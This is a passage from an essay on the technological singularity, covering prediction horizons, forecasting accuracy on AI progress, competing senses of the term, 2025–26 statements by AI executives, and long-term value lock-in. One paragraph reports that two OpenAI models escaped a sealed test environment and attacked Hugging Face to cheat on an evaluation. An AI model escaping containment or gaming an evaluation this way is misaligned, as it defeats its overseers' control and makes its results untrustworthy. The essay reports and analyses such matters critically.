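Biologists have used it as a simple model of an animal population from year to year. With r = 4, it is easy to see why errors grow. If we write x as sin²θ, then

4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ).

Each step doubles the angle θ, and so doubles any error in it. The error in x also doubles on average while it is small, and eventually grows too large for the forecast to be useful.

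For chaotic systems in general, the number of steps before this happens is about

n = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which small errors grow. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, for the logistic map at r = 4. If we can tolerate an error of 0.1 and start with an error of one millionth, the error can grow by a factor of 100,000, which takes 16.6 doublings.

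| Initial error | Steps until the error reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 6.6 |
| One millionth | 16.6 |
| One billionth | 26.6 |
| One trillionth | 36.5 |

In principle, a forecaster can predict any number of steps ahead, but each extra step requires measuring twice as accurately. Measuring a thousand times more accurately therefore adds only about 10 steps, however accurate the original measurement was.

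A forecaster who can no longer predict x still knows roughly how often it will fall in a given range. For almost any starting value, about a third of the numbers the rule produces are above 0.75. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in Berlin on a given day next July, but the city's climate makes it almost certain that July will be warmer than January.

Sandberg summarises an economic version of the problem from Hamacher, who thought the growth models of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil were too coarse because they ignored competition and coordination problems. Hamacher used a simple market in which the quantity on sale determines the price, which producers then use to decide how much to offer next. The price may settle, cycle or behave chaotically, depending on the shape of the supply and demand curves. In the chaotic case, the Lyapunov exponent sets a prediction horizon, a limit on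 how far ahead the price can be predicted. Adjusting the model to mimic one product replacing another made such a horizon more likely.

Decisions in this market can become unpredictable even though the producers follow one fixed rule and are not superhuman. But the model covers a single product, and real producers change their rule when they notice it is losing them money. The model shows that rapid substitution of technologies could shorten the prediction horizon, but not that it does so in any actual economy.

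### Why faster change brings the horizon nearer

The formula counts steps, and a step can take any length of time. Seventeen steps take 17 years if farmers set their output once a year, but only 17 hours if online sellers adjust their prices every hour. If a process speeds up without changing in any other way, the number of foreseeable steps stays the same, but those steps cover less time.

The same may hold for society. Suppose a forecast remains useful until the world has changed by a fixed amount K, and the pace of change v grows exponentially at a rate g. The horizon in years is then

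H = (1/g) ln(1 + gK/v).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose today's pace of change is 1, the pace doubles every ten years, and K is 20 years of change at today's pace.

| Years from now | Pace of change | Horizon (years) | Latest foreseeable date (years from now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 4.3 | 24.3 |
| 30 | 8 | 2.3 | 32.3 |
| 50 | 32 | 0.6 | 50.6 |

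The distance ahead that people can predict keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the latest date they can foresee keeps moving forward. Someone today cannot foresee what the world will be like in 24 years, but someone 20 years from now can, because that date will then be only four years away. Every date eventually becomes foreseeable, so there is no fixed date beyond which prediction is impossible.

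Prediction would hit a wall if the amount of change became infinite at a definite date. Suppose the pace of change is inversely proportional to the time left before a date 50 years from now. With the same K, a forecaster can always see 33% of the way to that date, which is 16.5 years today but only four months when one year is left. Nobody can ever see past the date. The wall is believable only if the infinity is, and growth models that reach infinity stop applying before they get there.

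Forecasts also probably do not become unreliable after a fixed amount of change. Change in general has no unit of measurement, and some forecasts depend more on how many years pass. For example, everyone who will be 60 in 2080 has already been born, so demographers can estimate their number fairly well unless death rates or migration change drastically. Accelerating technology would shorten the range of computing forecasts much more than that of demographic forecasts like this one.

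### Whether a moving horizon is a singularity

Like Lorrey, Chislenko pictured a horizon that people never reach. He preferred "concept horizon" to "singularity" because the former implies an observer and many possible points of entry. He expected development to outpace people with unaided minds, but thought that research organisations might have increasingly accurate models of the whole system. A laboratory and a shopkeeper would then have different horizons in the same year, and both horizons would move over time.

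The term "singularity" hardly fits a horizon of this kind. A singularity is supposed to be a particular point in history, but this horizon moves as time passes, and nothing in particular happens when people reach a date that once lay beyond it. It also does not distinguish the coming decades from the past, since people in 1900 could see only so far ahead too.

The best argument for the name "singularity" is that the prediction horizon may become shorter than the time people need to act. If a power station takes ten years to plan and build, its planners need to forecast demand at least ten years ahead. In the table's example, the horizon falls below ten years after about five years, and from then on planners have to build without knowing whether anyone will need the power. This threshold is important, but it comes at a different date for every kind of decision. It also resembles the failure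 of governance described by the pace sense of the term more than it resembles Vinge's opaque wall.

### How well people have forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts between the 1980s and 2003. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. He later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Accuracy declines faster for some subjects than for others. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

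More recent evidence is about AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants and 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The participants included experts in their fields and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI systems reached on three tests.

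| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

One unlikely result doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong, since events with a 20% probability should happen a fifth of the time. Three unlikely results are stronger evidence of error. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 740 chance of all three happening. But the same improvements in AI raise scores on every test, so the results are evidence of bias, but much weaker evidence than those odds would imply.

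The pattern continued in a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026). The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast, although later scores could be lower because the problems change over time.

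Forecasters have been revising their expectations. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved about two decades closer between early 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters and 2037 from the public. In 2022, the superforecasters had been more doubtful than the experts.

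Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median forecasts were about right or fairly close on four tests and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench, which covers computer security. Some forecasters had apparently ignored the trend on Cybench because the test seemed hard. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that forecasters were about right on test scores in 2025, but that they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

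So forecasters in the 2020s have mostly underestimated AI's abilities, and their errors have been larger for forecasts several years ahead than for those one year ahead. Some earlier forecasts expected too much. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Kurzweil's 2023 date for brain-level hardware at $1,000 was also too early. The recent errors concern test scores, which can rise much faster than AI's effects on the rest of life.

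These results give some support to the idea that rapid change shortens how far ahead people can predict, since forecasts about a fast-moving field went wrong within three years. But forecasters who have repeatedly been too cautious can partly correct this by raising their estimates, as the superforecasters seem to have done. Errors caused by chaos can't be corrected this way because they don't favour one direction.

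### Whether AI could see further

AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments too. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes four quarterly comparisons between AI forecasters and human professionals, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The AI systems scored lower every time, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. Chance could explain the second gap but probably not the others. The gap showed no sign of narrowing over that year, though AI systems have improved greatly since.

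Some researchers claim that AI already matches superforecasters, but they tested it on questions whose answers were known. The AI may have learned an answer from its training data or found it through a poorly filtered search. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust such claims.

ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison, avoids this by using questions about events that have not yet happened. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have been settled, and most of those looked only a short way ahead. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in casting doubt on machine forecasts, but the limitation is real because skill at predicting the next month doesn't establish skill at predicting the next decade.

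AI could still help where human forecasts fail for avoidable reasons, because it could read more evidence than any person, update thousands of forecasts every day and correct for known biases. It would help much less where small errors grow quickly. In the logistic map, a forecaster who starts with an error of one millionth can predict 16.6 steps ahead. If AI doubled the pace of such a process, forecasting the same number of years ahead would require predicting 33.2 steps, and the initial error would have to be 100,000 times smaller.

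Popper's argument also applies to any AI that makes discoveries, since it could not predict what it had yet to discover. Even if an AI could predict events ten years ahead, people would have to wait ten years to check its forecasts. By then they would probably be using a different system, in a world that earlier systems had helped to change.

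## Which meanings imply which others

If AI sped up research, technology would advance faster, people would find it harder to keep up, and forecasts would go out of date sooner. One development could then be a singularity in several senses at once. Each sense still involves a different claim, and evidence against one claim may not count against the others.

| Sense | What happens | Assumption about human capacity | Assumption about predictability | What would count against it |
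|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Technology changes faster than people can understand, absorb or govern it | It grows more slowly than technology, and nothing else makes up the difference | None | Backlogs shrink in most kinds of work while technology speeds up |
| Growth | Technology or the economy grows exponentially or faster | None, unless growth depends on human work or ideas | Past trends are regular enough to extend | Growth levels off although spending on research keeps rising |
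| Explosion | Intelligent systems build more intelligent ones in a feedback loop | People can build the first system in the loop | The loop is regular enough to reason about, even if its products are not | Machines do the research, yet each doubling of ability takes longer than the last |
| Prediction | People today cannot foresee what happens beyond a threshold | Present human minds are too limited, or too slow, to anticipate what comes | Strong form: nothing useful can be known. Weak form: far less can be known than about past futures | Forecasts of the world beyond the threshold prove as accurate as older forecasts of other periods |

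Evidence can disprove the first three senses before any dramatic change occurs. The prediction sense is harder to check because evidence against it appears only after the threshold.

### Five test cases

None of the four senses implies another. One sense implies another only if the first can never hold without the second. There are twelve possible implications, counting "growth implies pace" and "pace implies growth" separately, and five imagined futures are enough to provide a counterexample to each.

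| Case | Pace | Growth | Explosion | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology piles up unabsorbed and machine intelligence stalls | yes | no | no | no |
| One superintelligence pursues a known goal | no | no | only if a loop produced it | not for whatever the goal covers |
| Brain emulations double the economy every month | for ordinary humans | yes | no | only in part |
| A superintelligence acts slowly through human institutions | no | no | no | yes, at long range |
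| Augmented people keep up with very fast change | no | yes | yes | yes |

The first case comes from Vinge, who in 1998 imagined an analyst of 2050 explaining why superhuman machines had obviously never been possible. In that history, every attempt to build a very large software system fails. He set some of his fiction in a similar world, where progress levels off within a few hundred years and people remember our time as the "era of failed dreams". People in such a world could still fall behind, because even steady invention produces a backlog if their capacity to absorb it is small or shrinking. But no loop starts, growth does not last, and a novelist can foresee the future well enough to set stories in it.

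Vinge also thought that how engineers designed the largest systems would help tell this future from his Singularity. He would bet on the stall if they kept using deterministic methods, and he expected the Singularity if they turned to non-deterministic, biological ones. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. The breakthrough in neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming rule by rule, came about fourteen years later. By his test, the stall now looks less likely, but the test doesn't show whether people will keep up or whether anyone can foresee the result.

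For the second case, suppose a superintelligence's only goal is to keep the Earth's average temperature within a tenth of a degree of its 1950 level, and it can do so. Someone who knew this could forecast the temperature in 2200 better than any climate scientist can now, but would not know how the machine would control it or what it would do to people who interfered. Knowing the goal makes only the things it covers predictable, so a goal that covered most of human life would leave much less uncertain. People could not overrule the machine because it would be too powerful, not because change would be too fast, so this is not a singularity in the pace sense.

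The emulation economy in Hanson's *The Age of Em* grows rapidly without an intelligence explosion, since ems are copies of ordinary human minds and none is cleverer than the person it came from. Whether this economy fits the pace sense depends on who is trying to keep up. It doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which would be far too fast for ordinary humans to keep up with. But for an em that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, a month feels like about 83 years, so the economy seems to grow by only about 0.8% a year, more slowly than the world economy grows for us.

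The fourth case shows that change can be slow even when people cannot foresee the distant future. Suppose a superintelligence can only write proposals, and a ministry spends two years considering each one. The economy and daily life would change at about their present speed, and anyone could read a proposal two years before it took effect. But nobody alive today could say what the superintelligence would propose in thirty years.

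The last case reverses this. Researchers with brain implants design better implants, which other researchers then use to design the next ones. This is a feedback loop even though no independent machine takes part. If the implants also help people test, teach and regulate as fast as technology advances, the augmented population keeps up. But people today, who have no implants, still could not have foreseen where the process would lead.

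These cases show only what is logically possible. In practice one sense often makes another more likely, and Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, traces much of the confusion to writers who conflate things that will probably, but not necessarily, happen together. Each inference needs a further premise. An intelligence explosion produces explosive economic growth only if factories, laboratories and customers can use the extra intelligence. Growth outpaces people only if their capacity grows more slowly. An explosion makes the future unpredictable only if the new minds decide most of what happens and forecasters cannot work out the results from the minds' goals or from physical limits. Even good evidence that machines can improve themselves does not establish this last premise, so anyone who infers an unknowable future from self-improvement has to defend it separately.

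### Strong claims that contradict one another

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about writers who blend his three schools into "Singularity paste", although the schools' strong claims tend to contradict one another. In his example, a forecast for 2099 extends today's curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, which conflicts with both the strong Event Horizon claim and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

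Those two claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim is that the loop will continue until it has produced minds orders of magnitude more powerful than ours, which is a forecast about what happens after the first smarter-than-human mind appears. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know that the loop won't stop after one step.

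One could reply that we may be able to predict when the singularity will happen even if we can't predict what will follow. The growth of computing power, for example, might let us estimate when machines will match the brain, but not what they will do next.

This reply removes the contradiction for a forecast that stops at the threshold, but Kurzweil's forecasts go further. He expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, and machines could start to outthink people from then on. The reply could defend that date, but not his date of 2045 for the Singularity or his figure for the computing power of 2099. It also helps less against the Intelligence Explosion school, because machines may speed up research before they surpass the researchers. Progress would then outpace the old curve before the threshold, and a date read off that curve would be too late.

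Transpolitica rejects the premise that the timing of the singularity can be predicted at all. A forecast based on hardware trends leaves out software and single breakthroughs that unlock much wider progress, as neural networks did around 2012. It also assumes that society will stay stable enough to keep supporting the work. Transpolitica compares the singularity to a nuclear bomb triggered by the decay of a radioactive atom. Everyone knows the explosion will be devastating, but nobody can predict when it will happen.

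Here the content is better known than the timing, which is the reverse of the letter example. An event with unpredictable timing can still have exact probabilities. If the atom's half-life is ten years, the bomb has a 50% chance of exploding within ten years and about a 7% chance in any one year, provided that it has not already exploded. Ten years without an explosion would not change the odds for the next ten. The singularity differs from the bomb because people can revise their estimates as they watch AI improve, but they have no half-life to start from.

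Timing and content are separate questions, so a forecaster can claim to know the answer to either one without contradiction, but the claim still needs evidence. Kurzweil's date for brain-level hardware was too early, and expert forecasters in the 2020s mostly expected AI progress to come later than it did, so confidence about timing needs better support than a smooth curve has given so far.

### If superintelligence turned out to be predictable

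Bostrom asked in 1998 whether the arrival of superintelligence would count as a singularity if the world afterwards turned out to be predictable. The machine that controls the temperature is a partial example. If a feedback loop produced it, its arrival was a singularity in the explosion sense, but not in the prediction sense to the extent that people could foresee the results. The two-point definition Vinge gave that year would be only half satisfied, because superhuman intelligence would exist but progress would be no less understandable than before.

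Bostrom was right that this is a question about words, but it can still matter. Two people who had bet on whether the singularity would come by 2045 could agree on every fact about the machine and disagree about who had won. To avoid this, they would have to write down which observation settles the bet, and they would then no longer need the word "singularity" in its terms.

Another reason to keep unpredictability out of the definition is that including it makes "nobody can foresee what follows the singularity" true by definition, so no evidence about actual machines could count against it. Evidence could show the claim to be false if it were made separately, about superintelligence. Bostrom wanted unpredictability left out because he thought it stopped people from thinking about what comes afterwards.

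### Announcements that it has begun

Since 2025, the heads of several AI companies have said that the singularity is near or already here, but they mean different things by it.

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then predicted systems that arrive at new insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, although he found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. Nothing that crosses the event horizon of a black hole can come back, and Altman seems to have borrowed this idea of a point of no return rather than the limit on prediction that mattered to Vinge.

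Altman rejects a singularity in the pace sense, because he expects that people will adapt and that each new wonder will soon seem routine. His "takeoff" belongs to the explosion sense, but he claims only that AI tools help researchers build better AI. He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from a system that rewrites its own code. He mainly describes growth, along "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly used the same observation in 2006 to argue that no moment on such a curve is special, which would mean that nothing took off in 2025.

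Altman also mentions scientists who say that AI has made them two or three times more productive. Even if they are right, this would support an explosion only if the extra output made the next improvement come sooner, creating a feedback loop. A tool could instead triple output once and then stop improving.

In January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, announced that 2026 was the year of the singularity. According to Kikar HaShabbat's *נקודת האל-חזור* (2026), an Israeli news report, he was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had said that AI coding tools let him finish more projects in one holiday than in the previous ten years. Holz's experience is evidence that AI can greatly speed up one programmer, which is relevant to the growth sense. It does not show that society as a whole got more software, let alone that the tools were improving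 themselves. In the much larger sample that Demirer and colleagues studied, releases rose far less than the amount of code.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He ended a Google event in May 2026 by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity". In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said that the word, as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in". The two remarks don't quite agree, because being at the foothills implies that the singularity is still ahead. His evidence was that AI agents and coding tools had begun to work properly and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up.

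In a July essay quoted in Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, Hassabis gave a more specific estimate, that the effect of AI could be "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". This is a claim about growth, since ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year. He also raised a worry about pace, warning that competition between companies and countries was moving faster than researchers' understanding of the risks.

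Hassabis plainly does not mean that an intelligence explosion has happened, since he thinks machines have yet to reach the human level. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports an October interview in which he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, in two to three years. The article treats this as a change of mind because he had said three to five years at the start of 2026. Most of the change is due to time passing. The earlier range ran from about the start of 2029 to the start of 2031, and the new one runs from late 2028 to late 2029, so the near end has moved by only a few months.

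In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Altman said on a podcast that month, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Musk agreed, in reply to a post that listed the attack among recent advances. The attack is good evidence that one company failed to control its models. This supports at most the governance part of the pace sense, and only weakly, because OpenAI was able to shut the models down and a careless company can lose control of ordinary technology. The attack is not evidence either way about whether machines are building more intelligent machines.

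Some objections to Altman also mixed up the senses. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. None of the four senses requires that, since a feedback loop could run on goals that people had chosen.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, came closer to the point by asking whether the models improve themselves. They answered that a model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that attacked Hugging Face was not changed by the attack. This is a good reply to anyone who took the attack for an awakening, but a weaker one to Good, whose machine designs a successor rather than changing itself. Riemer and Peter grant that models already write code and generate training data for later systems, but stress that people start every round of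 the work. The remaining disagreement is about how much of this work machines have taken over and how strong the resulting feedback loop is. Cunningham and colleagues found that present loops were still too weak to sustain themselves.

Riemer and Peter also argue that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could surpass people, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If so, "smarter than humans" has no exact meaning. But an intelligence explosion does not require such a scale. Chalmers pointed out that it is enough for AI systems to get better at building AI systems, even if they are bad at other tasks.

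On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He did not say which model he meant. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) treated the problem as solved, but Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, a French podcast episode, said that the proof still needed confirmation.

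Even a correct proof would be far from enough to support Musk's conclusion, because it would settle one problem in one field, and a superintelligence has to excel in nearly every field. A mathematician and a machine also worked on the proof together, so it is at least as good an example of intelligence amplification as of superintelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to matching an eight-year-old. His examples show that machine ability is very uneven, but they don't refute Musk, because a mind that drives poorly could still surpass every living scientist.

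Musk's second sentence needs a separate argument, since a superintelligence could exist without any feedback loop. Part of that argument comes from Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work and, according to Zoom Tech, thinks AI may soon automate much of scientific research, including research on AI. Success in mathematics would be some evidence for this. But a proof is complete once found and is easy to check, while testing an idea for a better AI model often requires a long and expensive training run.

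### Whether to keep the word

Sandberg notes that some critics want to avoid the term altogether because it has so many meanings. The announcements of 2025 and 2026 are probably the best evidence for their view. Anyone can check the claims "AI tools sped up a programmer" and "two models escaped from a test". Calling either one the singularity adds no information and suggests that everything else people associate with the word is happening too.

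The word also invites ridicule. Yudkowsky complained that people who hear of it second-hand often learn none of the three theses and conclude only that some nerds have a "geek religion". In 1998 Peter McCluskey, one of Hanson's commentators, suggested "the transcendence" as a replacement. Vinge liked this term because it did not imply that anything becomes infinite, but he noted that people sometimes connect it with religious transformations, so it would have done little to reduce the ridicule.

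The best argument for keeping the word "singularity" is that people need a name for the combination of claims. Transpolitica uses it for a radical break in human history, set off by AI more intelligent than humans, that takes at most about a decade and has an outcome that is practically impossible to foresee. If the core claims support one another, this combination is more likely than it would be if they were unrelated, and it deserves a name. Historians still write about the Industrial Revolution, although the term covers machines, factories, growing cities and rising output, which did not all arrive together. The obvious substitutes, "AGI" and "superintelligence", are not much clearer, because researchers have no agreed threshold for either, according to NDTV's report.

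The word is harder to defend as already having an exact meaning, because Vinge's 1993 essay uses it in several senses, as Sandberg observes, and includes routes through amplified human minds. Riemer and Peter say the meaning is exact, and credit that essay with defining the singularity as the point where machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control. Transpolitica's definition does not mention self-improvement, so a superintelligence that transformed the world within ten years but never built a successor could be a singularity under that definition and not under Riemer and Peter's.

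"Singularity" works reasonably well as the name of a subject, where readers expect to find several ideas, but not as a claim that something has happened. Anyone who says the singularity has begun should be able to say which sense they mean and what would show they were wrong. Hassabis takes it to mean "the era that we're in", and nothing could show that claim to be wrong, because we will always be in some era.

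## Whether the far future becomes more or less predictable afterwards

On Vinge's view, nobody can foresee what lies beyond the threshold, including the distant future. There is also an argument that the far future would become easier to predict once superintelligence existed. Nobody today can say who will govern Europe in the year 12,000, because no government has ever lasted long enough for its aims to be a guide to such a distant date. But agents with enough power might keep the world as they wanted it indefinitely, and a forecaster who knew their aims would then know a good deal about that year.

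### The track hypothesis

Bostrom made this argument in his 1998 comment on Vinge and named it the track hypothesis:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they will be able to choose its values.
2. It will not change its most fundamental values later.
3. Its technology will let it make the world fit those values.
4. So the values of its creators will determine the state in which the world ends up.

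He called each possible final state an attractor. It contains as much of the ruling value as the available matter allows, and once events start heading towards it, they end there. To identify the attractors, a forecaster lists the values that many of the most influential people will plausibly hold when the first superintelligence appears. With eight equally likely values on the list, the forecaster has only 3 bits of uncertainty about the final state, even if the events leading up to it are as hard to predict as Deep Blue's moves.

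Bostrom defended the second premise against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will rebel and look for a worthier purpose. He thought this tendency was at most a fact about human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe's matter into park benches, except that nobody would have a reason to build one. His reply shows that intelligence alone need not change a goal, but a mind that learns for a million years might still lose its original goal. Bostrom acknowledged that the first premise assumes the creators make no serious mistake.

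Eight tracks may also be far too few. People usually want several things at once, and a ruler who cares about liberty, happiness and natural beauty has to decide how much of each to give up for the others. Each set of priorities could lead to a different final state. Even a forecaster who guessed the right values would still have to work out which arrangement of matter would maximise them, which Bostrom admitted is difficult.

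### How an institution could preserve its values

The track hypothesis is simplest if a single agent is in charge. Bostrom later used "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It makes the far future predictable only if its aims last, and every government so far has changed its aims or fallen.

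Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a set of ruling values, that persists for a very long time once reached. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The AGI would need only about human ability, because the argument depends on its durability and loyalty. The table lists four reasons why past governments changed or fell, and how an institution run by AGI might avoid each.

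| Cause of change | Past example | How the institution might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | It has no rival of comparable strength |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Software does not age, and copies replace lost machines |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Invention comes to an end, or the institution stops it |
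| Revolt | Soldiers join a coup or fail to stop it | Loyal machines do the soldiers' work |

Ending ageing may extend dictators' rule less than one would expect. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Sandberg's analysis, in which the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

An institution also has to preserve its values, and a written constitution cannot settle questions its drafters never considered. The institution could instead store minds, either emulations of its founders or AIs that had discussed many test cases with them, and restart one whenever a new question came up. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means.

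Extra copies protect stored data from damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of seven about once in three million. Failures of copies in one building are not independent, since a single fire could destroy them all, so the institution would have to spread the copies across the Earth and later across space.

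Perfect storage does not guarantee that an AI's goals stay the same, because a working AI has to learn, and learning could change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution reset its AIs often and let freshly restarted copies check the decisions of those that had learned more. It could also give several copies the same information in different orders to see whether they reached the same verdict. If some argument regularly changed the goals of AIs that heard it, the institution could keep it from them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change.

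Popper's argument against predicting history applies only as far as new knowledge influences events, so it would be much weaker in a world where a powerful institution had stopped everyone from learning much. The far future may be most predictable in such a world.

Finnveden and colleagues regard their arguments about storage and defence as solid, but are less sure that AIs would keep their motives. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These claims are untested and concern only what is feasible. They accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution with a goal that its founders could never change.

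A singleton may not be necessary. MacAskill argues that several powers could settle into a permanent balance if defence became much easier than attack. In space, for instance, each group might keep the star systems it first occupied. Two states could build AIs to enforce a treaty if each could inspect the other's machines and confirm their aims. But castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone found a better way to attack, so a permanent balance would have to withstand every weapon that anyone could still invent.

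### What could undo a lock-in

Some people who doubt that values will last still think the far future is predictable. Finnveden and colleagues contrast their view with four others. In three of these, the outcome is already more or less certain: humanity dies out within a million years, evolution turns intelligent life into whatever reproduces best, or moral reflection leads everyone to the same goal. Only the fourth implies lasting unpredictability, because on that view nobody will ever be able to foresee what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.

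Hanson argued for a version of the evolutionary view in a 1998 paper on interstellar colonisation. He reasoned that competition would eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier, whatever the first colonists wanted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 99% of colonists spend some resources on things they enjoy and double their territory every 1,000 years, while 1% put everything into expansion and double theirs every 900. If space doesn't run out, the second group catches up after about 60,000 years. An observer could predict this without knowing which values most colonists began with.

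Selection works only if groups differ, and a dominant institution could limit the differences by preventing unauthorised space travel. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that values might stop affecting who wins if AIs were equally good at gathering resources for any goal. Owners with different values could then all tell their AIs to expand first and use the resources for their own goals later. This would not work for anyone who wants something now, such as a comfortable life for people already alive.

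A mistake in the original goal would leave the world stable but make forecasts based on the creators' values wrong. If the creators wanted happiness and the machine learned to maximise smiles, error correction would preserve the goal of smiles for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that people do not yet know how to reliably give advanced AI a chosen goal.

Even a correct goal depends on concepts that may become unclear. An AI told to protect democracy would have to decide who gets a vote once minds can copy themselves and merge. A freshly restarted judge would need to learn about that world before ruling, and the ruling might depend on how the judge learned about it.

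Immortal rulers raise a similar problem. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Vinge thought he would have to become something much greater to live for a million years, though he could imagine living for ten thousand. A ruler who changed that much might not keep the same aims. MacAskill answers that people will probably learn to modify their own minds, so a zealot could choose never to doubt again. Whether an immortal ruler's values lasted would then depend partly on whether the ruler wanted to keep them.

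Later discoveries could also upset an arrangement that seemed permanent. MacAskill expects this danger to end at technological maturity, when society has discovered essentially everything it could. But it would be hard to know when society had reached that point, because a century without discoveries might mean none remained or that nobody had looked in the right place. An institution that halted research would also be vulnerable to an alien civilisation that had kept going. Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the most likely threat to an otherwise permanent lock-in.

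### How small the risk has to be

A state that is unlikely to end in any one century can still be likely to end over many. If it has a probability q of ending in each century, the probability that it lasts n centuries is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

| Chance of ending per century | Lasts 100 centuries | Lasts 1,000 centuries | Lasts 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
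| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A state's risk per century has to be about a tenth as large for it to last ten times as long with the same probability. A short record of survival cannot show that the risk is that low. A state with a 1% risk per century still has a 97% chance of surviving three centuries, so 300 years of stability would barely distinguish the first row from the last.

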